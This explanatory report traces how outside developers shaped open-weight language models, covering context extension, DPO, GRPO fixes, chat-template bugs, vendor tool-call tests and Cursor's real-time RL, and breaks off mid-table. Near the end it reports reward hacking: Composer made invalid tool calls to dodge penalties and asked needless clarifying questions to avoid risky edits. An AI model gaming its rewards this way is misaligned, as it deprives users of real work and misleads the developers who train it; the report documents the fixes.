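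In June 2023, a pseudonymous blogger called kaiokendev and a team at Meta separately proposed dividing every token's position by s, the ratio of the new context length to the old one. With s = 4, the model treats token 8,000 as if it were at position 2,000. This method, position interpolation, needs some fine-tuning. It also slows the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions, which the model uses to tell neighboring tokens apart.

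Soon afterwards a user called bloc97 posted an alternative on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. The idea was to change the base instead of the positions, so that the slowest pair slows by the full factor s and the fastest pair does not slow at all. The slowest pair takes 2π·b^((d−2)/d) tokens to complete a turn, so the new base b′ has to satisfy

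b′^((d−2)/d) = s·b^((d−2)/d), which gives b′ = b·s^(d/(d−2))

With b = 10,000, d = 128 and s = 4, the new base is about 40,900. bloc97, who posted the method, called it "NTK-aware" scaling after neural tangent kernel theory, which suggests that networks have trouble learning fine detail when their input lacks high frequencies. The method took three lines of code and worked on LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning, which bloc97 lacked the resources to do. Volunteers soon added settings for it to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

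According to a blog post by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the method did worse than position interpolation after fine-tuning on long texts, because some pairs still reached angles outside the trained range. bloc97 posted a correction as a GitHub pull request. It slows each pair according to how many full turns the pair makes within the original context window. Pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed, pairs that make less than one slow by the full factor s, and the rest slow by an amount in between. In a LLaMA model with a 2,048-token window, 17 pairs keep their speed, 23 slow fully and 24 slow in part.

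Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, combined this correction with one more change. They multiplied the queries and keys by 0.1·ln(s) + 1, or about 1.28 when s is 16, which concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens. The table gives the number of tokens each pair takes to complete a turn when s = 4:

| Pair | Original RoPE | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
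| Fastest | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Middle | 628 | 2,513 | 1,270 | 2,060 |
| Slowest | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend the context window of Llama 2 7B from 4,096 tokens to about 131,000, with 384 hours of computing on A100 cards. They estimated that Meta's extension of Code Llama to about 100,000 tokens took 6,400 hours. Their results do not quite support their conclusion that YaRN had "no downsides", because the longest-context version scored 41.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 43.8 for the original model.

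By then the hobbyists had become professionals. The paper's contact addresses are "bloc" and "emozilla" at the start-up Nous Research. The name emozilla had appeared on another Reddit post, which proposed adjusting s as a text grows. The paper also lists affiliations with EleutherAI and the University of Geneva.

Laboratories were quick to use this work. Alibaba's first Qwen 7B used the variant from emozilla's post. Meta raised the base to one million in Code Llama. Peng and colleagues count this as NTK-aware scaling, but Meta called it something else and may have found it independently. DeepSeek used YaRN in V2 and V3, according to *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026). Alibaba recommends YaRN for long texts with Qwen3, and the configuration files of OpenAI's gpt-oss models list it too.

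Some 2026 models still use YaRN. NVIDIA's developer documentation page *DeepSeek V4* lists it as extending the model's context by a factor of 16, from 65,536 positions to just over a million. DeepSeek also lengthened its training texts in stages, from 4,000 tokens to a million, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Other developers have changed the recipe. Mellum 2, a small model from the software company JetBrains, applies YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole text, as OLMo 3 did earlier. On RULER, a test of long-context ability, this approach scored 0.64 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 0.52 for raising the base in every layer and 0.33 for leaving the base unchanged (*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026)). The start-up Zyphra went back to raising the base, first to one million and then to five million. It trained on 1.2 trillion tokens at a context of 32,000 and another 660 billion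 at 131,000 (*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026)).

A laboratory that can do that much long-text training has less need for a clever formula. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a two-stage YaRN recipe did worse than a one-stage NTK recipe on all three models tested, probably because it included fewer tokens at the full length. The computing resources that attention requires have also become a larger concern at a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4 compresses what it stores about earlier text, and Moonshot designed a hybrid linear attention mechanism for Kimi K3 to process long texts with fewer resources, as People's Daily reports.

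### Training on preferences

The next example began with academics. In 2022 and early 2023, a laboratory that wanted its model to give answers people prefer would first train a reward model on human comparisons between answers. It then used reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called PPO, to raise the reward without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. This could require four models in memory at once, and the training easily became unstable.

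In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Call the model in training π and a frozen copy of its starting point π_ref. PPO tries to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model has drifted, and β sets the price of drifting. Mathematicians know the formula for the best possible π given any reward. Solving it for the reward gives

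r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The standard model of choice takes the probability that someone prefers one answer to another to be σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. DPO therefore minimizes

−log σ(β·log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. At the start π equals π_ref, so the loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.474. All of this is ordinary training on a fixed file of answer pairs, which a small group can afford.

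Outsiders still lacked a large set of comparisons. Researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere supplied one with UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. *Zephyr*, an October 2023 paper from a team at Hugging Face, describes how the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which Mistral had released a month earlier, on a set of conversations called UltraChat and then applied DPO with the UltraFeedback comparisons. The resulting model beat Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times its size, on a conversation test called MT-Bench.

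GPT-4 scored both the answers used to train Zephyr and Zephyr's answers on MT-Bench, so part of Zephyr's success may have come from learning to write answers that GPT-4 scores highly. The team also left open whether the method would work as well on much larger models.

Laboratories soon adopted direct preference optimization (DPO). Mistral used it for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct in December 2023. Meta used it in 2024 for all the Llama 3 instruction models, including the one with 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba used it in Qwen2.5. It is hard to say how much Zephyr, Hugging Face's DPO-trained model, influenced them, because their researchers could have learned the method directly from the Stanford paper that introduced it. Mistral had the most obvious reason to notice Zephyr, which was built on Mistral's own 7B model.

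Reinforcement learning has since taken over much of this work. DPO learns from existing answers, which other models had written in UltraFeedback's case. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check new answers, so a model can try many solutions and learn from the ones that work. DeepSeek-V4's post-training starts with separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek combines them by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the specialists. The American nonprofit Ai2 still kept a DPO stage in OLMo 3 in late 2025.

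DeepSeek also took some of the replacements from outsiders. *DeepSeek-V4* cites a 2025 article from Thinking Machines and earlier academic work for on-policy distillation. DeepSeek trained most of the model's weights with Muon instead of the usual Adam-type algorithm. Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024, and Moonshot adapted it for large models. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the update has about equal strength in every direction. DeepSeek used it to pre-train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

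### Reproducing and correcting DeepSeek-R1

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and a description of the training, but not the training code or data. Outsiders were most interested in R1-Zero, an experimental version trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. Within weeks, three groups published small reproductions using Qwen2.5 models: TinyZero (University of California, Berkeley), SimpleRL (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) and Open-Reasoner-Zero (the Chinese start-up StepFun with academic partners).

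DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, is a cheaper alternative to PPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward R, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it.

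*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that both divisions distort the training. If two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, each have an advantage of −1, every token in the short answer gets a penalty of 0.01 and every token in the long one gets only 0.001. Because the penalty per token is smaller for long wrong answers, the model's wrong answers grow longer. The same effect favors shorter answers when they are correct.

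Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the advantages. If one of eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it triples them.

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" while solving problems before any reinforcement learning. The length bias is older than GRPO. Several popular open-source implementations of PPO contained the same division by length, although the published PPO formula does not, so anyone who trained with them got the bias too.

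Their fix, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes R minus the group's mean, and a token's penalty no longer depends on the length of its answer. Wrong answers stopped growing longer. The team used the method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 cards. The resulting model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics contest, which was then a record for a model of that size.

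Liu and colleagues worked mainly at Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singaporean internet company, and at two universities in Singapore. In the same month, the Chinese company ByteDance, a direct rival of DeepSeek, published DAPO with Tsinghua University. *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains that DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers, so every token counts equally. In the example above, each token of either wrong answer would get a penalty of 1/1,100. DAPO also drops questions that the model always or never gets right, since the answers to them all have an advantage of zero. It also lets a single update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further than before.

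In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), other researchers found the same bias and traced it largely to training on incorrect answers. The practical effect of the bias varied, though. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated an experiment on correct and incorrect examples with the unbiased version and found the same trends. *λ-GRPO* describes the corrections as only partly effective and proposes letting the model learn how to weight its tokens.

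Laboratories adopted several of these changes within months. When training Magistral, a reasoning model from June 2025, Mistral stopped dividing by the length of each answer, dropped questions whose answers all scored the same and raised the limit on increases in probability, as DAPO had. Ai2 used similar changes in OLMo 3 and also removed the division by the standard deviation, following Dr. GRPO. DeepSeek still trained V4's specialists with GRPO, but the name doesn't show which form of the calculation it used.

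### Results that may hold only for Qwen

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from experiments on Qwen models, which are unusual in ways that affect the results. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B questions from five mathematics tests in several formats. It averaged 38.2% with the question alone, 23.8% with four worked examples (the traditional method), and 0.0% with the instructions DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. The team suspects that Alibaba had pre-trained the model on questions joined to their answers. If so, a researcher who starts training with an unsuitable format may see a huge improvement that is mostly the model recovering abilities it already had.

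In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so wrong answers were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer contest, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research.

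Shao and colleagues attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping can bias them toward what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which helps it with mathematics.

Others suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. When given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that could not have been in the model's training data, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that this kind of training leads Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

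Memorization probably explains much of the result on MATH-500, but it cannot explain all of it. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found gains from random rewards on other model families and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped training with random rewards mainly affected entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

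The latest evidence also extends beyond Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens. When each prompt also contained an instruction to solve a math problem and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Results were very different without the instruction, and the same was true for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of OLMo 2's gain may come from learning to present answers in the required form.

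The criticism of GRPO's length bias holds despite this dispute, because the bias follows from the formula whatever model is trained. The record score on AIME 2024 is weaker evidence, because Liu and colleagues obtained it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba released several months after the contest. To learn how much a new training method would help its own model, a laboratory has to test the method on that model, with questions written after the pre-training data was collected.

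## How do developers' reports and requests change the next release?

Many users of an open-weight model notice when it won't load, answers in the wrong language or fails to stop, but few can propose a new training method. Reports of these faults often lead the laboratory to change the small text files it publishes beside the weights. Staff can correct a wrong entry in one of those files without retraining the model, and the public record may show who found the error. Changes to the weights take longer, and the main evidence that users prompted them is usually the laboratory's own statement.

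### What each channel carries

Developers use GitHub mostly to report faults in code. They open an issue with the software version, the commands and the error message so that others can reproduce the problem. In a Hub discussion, a user can also attach a corrected file for the publisher's staff to merge. On Discord and Reddit, users post more informal feedback, such as first impressions, comparisons with rival models and settings that seemed to work. Hosting companies, which run a model for paying customers, can contact the laboratory directly with results from thousands of requests. Some laboratories advertise several channels. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, a notice to developers, lists an email address, a forum and a Discord server.

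These public pages may lag behind a laboratory's work. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that, because of China's internet firewall, the team works in a private repository and copies updates to GitHub and Hugging Face about once a week.

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, including Meta's Llama, Ai2's OLMo and Singapore's SEA-LION. They sorted collaboration into six areas: models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community work such as documentation. Few outsiders take part before a release. Companies treat training methods as trade secrets, and a partner who joins late can disrupt experiments that the team planned months earlier. The researchers found especially little collaboration in post-training. One exception was a Hugging Face team that gave start-ups an unfinished version of its SmolLM model and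 used their comments before releasing the final one.

After a release, anyone can give feedback, but people tend to report what has already gone wrong. Their reports can still improve later models. Outside researchers found "glitch tokens", which make a model fail in strange but repeatable ways, and traced the problem partly to tokens that hardly appear in the training data. A developer at Ai2 said that this finding started a line of work that "made our models better". Ai2 publishes its training data, which made the explanation much easier to check.

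The interviews included nobody from Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek or Moonshot. They describe how open projects in general handle feedback, but provide little information about the Chinese laboratories whose models now lead in derivatives and use.

### What users post on Hugging Face

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read what people actually write on model pages. They started with 1,280 popular models, kept those with at least 50 discussion threads and removed unsuitable ones, which left 21 text models and 17 that also handle images or other media. From 3,630 usable threads they drew 331 at random for each group. Two people labeled all 662 threads by topic, and a thread could have several labels. The table shows each category's share of the labels:

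| Category | What users discuss | Text models | Multimodal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | Access, instructions, loading, fine-tuning | 54.9% | 46.6% |
| Functionality | Abilities and quality of output | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Performance | Memory, hardware, speed | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| General experience | Praise, promotion of users' own projects | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Reliability | Crashes, garbled output, bias | 6.0% | 4.2% |
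| Supportability | Compatibility with other software | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Comparison | Benchmarks, other models and versions | 3.3% | 4.2% |

The most common topic on text models was permission to download, with 69 threads. Most of these came from Llama pages, where users have to apply for access, and some applicants waited days or got a rejection without a reason. Seven of the 21 text models were Llama models, so a selection with fewer of them would have produced fewer such complaints. Another 42 threads on text models asked for a permanent identifier so that researchers could cite the model. On multimodal models, the most common topic was output quality, with 46 threads, but 31 of those were about a single image editor that a volunteer maintains.

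Little of this feedback could guide a training run, because only 33 of the 399 labels on text models, about 8%, concerned core abilities or abnormal output. A laboratory could address most of the rest with clearer documentation, a different license or a corrected file.

Liu, Yu and colleagues' sample excludes pull requests, in which a user proposes an exact change to a file. Pull requests are less common than questions, but they are the easiest kind of feedback to trace from complaint to fix.

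### How one wrong token spoils an answer

A chat template is the text format that marks who is speaking. Without it, nothing clearly marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Each model family has its own markers, which the model learns during post-training.

Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, came out with the wrong end marker in its tokenizer settings. Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) described the fault on January 10, 2025. It worked like this:

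1. The template joins the conversation into one string. For a single question, the string contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that ends the turn and a marker that opens the assistant's turn.
2. The model writes an answer and then the end-of-turn marker.
3. The software compares each new token with the one listed as the end of an answer. Phi-4's file listed a different marker, which normally separates whole documents in training data.
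4. The software finds no match, shows the end-of-turn marker as if it belonged to the answer, and lets the model continue until it writes the end-of-document marker.

In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, the programmer Simon Willison recognized the symptom because Phi-4 had been adding a strange marker to the end of its answers in his own experiments a few days before.

The same wrong entry could do more damage during fine-tuning. Training software pads the examples in a batch to equal length. If one example has 300 tokens and another has 500, the software adds 200 padding tokens to the shorter one and ignores them when it calculates the error. Phi-4 also used its end token for padding, so the software could ignore the token that ends an answer too. A model fine-tuned this way may never learn to end its answers. Unsloth also found that the template always opened an assistant's turn, even when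 the program using it had not requested one.

Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, published repaired copies of Phi-4. Its evidence that they worked better was weak, consisting of Reddit users' tests and scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard comparison also included a second change, the conversion of Phi-4's weights to Llama's layout. But the stray marker was easy to reproduce, and Microsoft took the report seriously.

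A Microsoft employee with the username gugarosa turned Unsloth's suggestions for Phi-4 into a pull request, *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, and tested whether the model lost any ability. A user asked whether changing the end token might disrupt where answers stop. The employee replied that Phi-4 had seen the end-of-document marker in pre-training, which could cause such problems, and that this was one reason for not merging immediately. After the merge, Microsoft's *special_tokens_map.json* listed the end-of-turn marker as the end token and an unused token as the padding token.

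In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, one user complains that Microsoft took "almost a month" to apply a fix that was public within days of the release, and that many people would keep the faulty copy forever. The second point also applies to derivatives, since a correction on Microsoft's page doesn't change the files other people have already copied.

More testing might have served users better than a quick merge of Unsloth's repairs. A separate file had originally listed both the end-of-document and end-of-turn markers as stop signals, but after the merge Microsoft's *generation_config.json* listed only the end-of-turn marker. By July 2026, a proposal on Phi-4's Hugging Face page reported that the model could answer correctly and then produce unrelated text up to the length limit. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model gave the end-of-document marker a probability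 of 0.72 and the end-of-turn marker 0.27. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore chose the end-of-document marker, which no longer stopped the model. The proposal would restore that marker as a stop signal and keep Unsloth's other repairs.

### Similar faults in other releases

Unsloth has found template and tokenizer faults in many major model releases. In the 2024 talk *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, Han described start tokens that appeared twice in Llama 3 prompts, and padding tokens identical to end tokens. In 2025 Unsloth fixed the template of OpenAI's gpt-oss. In 2026 it released an improved template for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, according to its *v0.1.48 beta* release notes.

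Developers also report wrong entries that aren't stop tokens. gpt-oss writes different kinds of text in separate channels, including one called "commentary" for calls to outside tools. A report on the Hub, *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, points out that the default template offers this channel even when the user has supplied no tools. The report says this breaks the model on nearly every task without tools, which seems exaggerated given how popular the models are. In August 2026, a year after the models came out, an outside developer was still distributing *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, which combines repairs from Unsloth and others, so OpenAI had apparently not fixed all the problems itself.

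Even when a fault is real, users may report it to the wrong people. After a laboratory releases a model, volunteers convert it, one program runs it, and often another manages the conversation. *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a forum thread about Google's 2026 model family, divides the possible repairs among those responsible for these stages. According to the thread, fine-tuning an adapter won't permanently fix the problem if the software is garbling messages in transit.

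*Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* reports that many models behaved oddly in Ollama, a program for running models at home. The Hugging Face page for a converted Gemma 4 model showed the full chat template, but Hugging Face was sending Ollama a much shorter one. Someone who saw only the odd answers could easily have blamed Google, Gemma's developer.

Other faults start with the laboratory. *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use* reports that Google's own template for a small Gemma 4 model may put old reasoning back into the conversation, after which the model repeats itself word for word. Sensible-looking repairs to a template can also make results worse. When a developer removed an apparently superfluous line break from Gemma 4's template, scores on several tool-calling tests fell by 7% or more.

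### Moonshot's checks on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is too large for most people to run, so many developers use it through hosting companies. The model specializes in tool calls, which are pieces of structured text that instruct a program to do something, such as search the web. A call with a missing field or a misspelled name usually fails. According to *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot received numerous reports of inaccurate tool calls, found large differences between hosts, and built a public test in response.

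The test sends the same 4,000 requests to every host and measures two things. Schema accuracy is the share of a host's tool calls that have the required form. The other measure compares the host's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. With P = 0.820 and R = 0.852, F1 is about 0.836. Moonshot's service averages only 0.84 when tested against itself, because the model's choices are partly random, so Moonshot accepts anything above 0.80. Selected results for the September 2025 version of K2, from a test on November 15, show that a host can pass one measure and fail the other:

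| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | at least 0.80 |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | at least 0.80 |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | at least 0.80 |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 0.51 |

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer who ran Moonshot's test on vLLM reports getting only 218 valid calls at first, about a sixth as many as Moonshot's service produced. The developer found three causes.

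The most important problem was a missing marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds this marker only if the software sends a particular setting. For security reasons, vLLM sends only settings that the model's code explicitly declares, and Kimi's code had accepted this one without declaring it. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued with plain text instead of replying. Moonshot's staff added the declaration on the Hub.

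vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, and the template copied the structure's brackets and labels into the conversation as if someone had typed them. Moonshot changed the template to handle empty messages in either form, original or converted.

The last cause was Kimi's naming rule, which requires the record of an earlier search to have a name like "functions.search:0". If the conversation contained "search:0" instead, the model sometimes copied that form, and vLLM discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service renames these records before passing them to the model, and the company advised hosts to do the same.

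After the repairs, valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which allows only tokens that fit the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent, so Moonshot began helping to add one. People who downloaded K2 had the same weights as Moonshot's paying customers but lacked two safeguards against faulty calls.

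The outsider's report, the repairs, and the test results from before and after are all public, and together they are strong evidence that the report changed what users got. The repairs were in place by November 15, about ten weeks after the September version came out. But neither the developer nor Moonshot had to retrain the model.

The experience also changed how Moonshot prepares a release. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, says that users had frequently reported strange benchmark scores since K2 Thinking, the reasoning model of November 2025. Moonshot traced many of these to wrong settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. It began enforcing the correct settings on its own service and expanded the test to six parts. One part makes the model write very long answers, because short tests can hide damage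 from quantization. Moonshot now also gives hosts early access to test versions, so that they can report some problems before the public release.

### Releases whose makers credited users

Laboratories also credit users for changes to the weights themselves. None of the announcements below gives the date of the first complaint, but nobody could complain about a model before it came out. The gap between two releases is therefore the longest that the first users could have waited:

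| Earlier release | Revised release | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, April 2025 | Separate thinking and non-thinking models, July 2025 | About 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 | About 1 month |
| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Qwen3.6, April 2026 | About 2 months |

The first Qwen3 models could either reason at length before answering or answer at once, and Qwen's documentation advertised "seamless switching" between the two modes. In July 2025 the team dropped this design and began training a separate model for each mode. The team said it made the change after "talking with the community and thinking it through" (quoted by the cloud company Nebius, 2025), and that separate training would give the best quality.

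The second reason alone would have been enough, because a model that learns both modes can confuse them. Qwen3-8B, for example, still wrote out some of its reasoning with thinking switched off. Users may have drawn attention to the problem, or the team may have seen it in its own tests and mentioned the community out of politeness. The separation didn't last. Qwen3.6 thinks by default and lets the user switch thinking off, according to FriendliAI's copy of its instructions. Since Alibaba brought combined models back within a year, users more likely disliked the quality of the first ones than the idea of combining the modes.

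DeepSeek's original V3.1 model sometimes mixed Chinese into English text or produced stray characters. Goldman covered its release in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (2025) on August 21. On September 22, DeepSeek announced an update, V3.1-Terminus, and thanked users for their feedback. DeepSeek promised "no more random chars" in the announcement, but on the model's Hub page it claimed only to have reduced them.

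The published scores don't show whether the repair worked, since none of the listed tests measures language mixing. SourceForge's *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus* lists gains from 30.0 to 38.5 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and from 66.0 to 68.4 on SWE Verified, a test of fixing software. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone could give the two models the same thousand prompts and count the stray characters. That would show whether the fault became rarer, but not whether user reports prompted the repair, because DeepSeek's staff read Chinese and English and could have noticed the fault themselves. DeepSeek's account is believable because the complaint is specific and the change matches it, though the record contains nothing like Phi-4's pull request.

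Qwen's model card describes Qwen3.6, released in April 2026, as "built on direct feedback from the community" and stresses stability and practical coding. That phrase doesn't identify a specific complaint, so outsiders have little to check. A Hugging Face discussion page for Qwen3.6 shows what such feedback can look like. Users praised the model, reported weights that wouldn't load in one program and asked for other sizes. One request, for versions with 122 and 397 billion parameters, drew 24 reactions. A laboratory can learn from such requests which models people would like to run, but not how to train them.

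DeepSeek also revised V4 in 2026, retraining V4-Flash between the preview and the formal version of July 31 without changing the model's size or structure, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026). The new version concentrates on agent tasks and works with OpenAI's Codex. DeepSeek (2026) also opened its August announcement of V4-Pro with agent upgrades. Developers who build agents clearly wanted these changes, but DeepSeek could have learned that from their messages, from usage logs or from its competitors' products.

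Google's 2026 update of Gemma 4 addressed faults much like those that users had reported. The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* reports that the largest improvement in tool-calling tests was 10.1%, in a telecommunications task, and that answers broke off less often. Google updated every model size but kept the name Gemma 4, and users objected. Two people can now correctly report different behavior from "Gemma 4", so a useful bug report has to identify the exact version of the files.

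## Who learns from the way people use open models?

Most users never report a fault, but their behavior can show whether an answer helped. They keep it, rewrite it, ask again or give up. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can record this behavior, within the limits of its contracts and privacy rules. A downloaded model runs on other people's machines, so its maker learns how people use it only if someone shares that information.

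The largest makers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, can see some of how people use their models because they also run chat services and sell access to the models. They cannot see use on other people's machines, which makes up a larger share of the total as an open model becomes more popular.

### Who can see what

| Who handles the request | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The maker, through its own chat service | Whole conversations, ratings, repeated questions |
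| The maker, through its paid interface for developers | Requests and answers, but rarely what the end user did next |
| A hosting company, such as Fireworks | The same, for models from many laboratories |
| A router, such as OpenRouter | Which models developers choose, and when they switch |
| An application company, such as Cursor | The task, the answer and what the user did with it |
| Someone running a private copy | Everything, and nobody else sees it |

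Contracts often forbid these companies to store or train on what they see, so the table shows the most each could learn.

Router operators are well placed to observe competition between models. Tunguz (2026) points out in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that developers on OpenRouter can switch models quickly and compare price with performance every day. The public rankings can show a laboratory that developers are leaving its model, but not why.

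Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why a laboratory might release a model's weights even if it loses information about how people use the model. Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own machines. But when another company runs the model for customers, that company gets their conversations.

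Application companies are in the best position to learn, since they can often tell whether an answer worked. A company that makes a programming tool, for example, can see whether the developer keeps or deletes the model's code.

### How Cursor trains on its users' reactions

Cursor makes a programming tool in which an AI agent reads and edits a developer's code. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The tool was renamed Grok Build on November 30, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

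Cursor was slow to say which model it had built its coding model, Composer, on. When the first version appeared, Willison noticed that the announcement left this out and that a Cursor researcher was evasive when people asked. Composer 2 came out in March 2026, and outsiders soon reported that it was derived from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms this. Cursor had compared candidate models on how well they predicted its own code, their programming knowledge and how efficiently they ran. It used the same Kimi weights for Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

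The company calls its method for learning from users real-time reinforcement learning. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
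4. The new version takes a set of tests, which can reveal that it has become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and starts again.

The speed matters because the rewards are noisy and the method works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the sessions. If a cycle took a month, Cursor might be correcting habits the model no longer had.

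In a comparison on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Cursor has not named the original model behind Composer 1.5, so these results may not involve Kimi.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first threw out sessions in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task and thereby avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

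The published scores for Composer 2 show much larger gains over its original model. CursorBench consists of tasks from the Cursor engineers' own work, SWE-bench Multilingual tests software repairs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests work on a command line. Cursor ran all the tests itself, and the figures in brackets are those that each model's maker reported:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
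|---|---|---|---|
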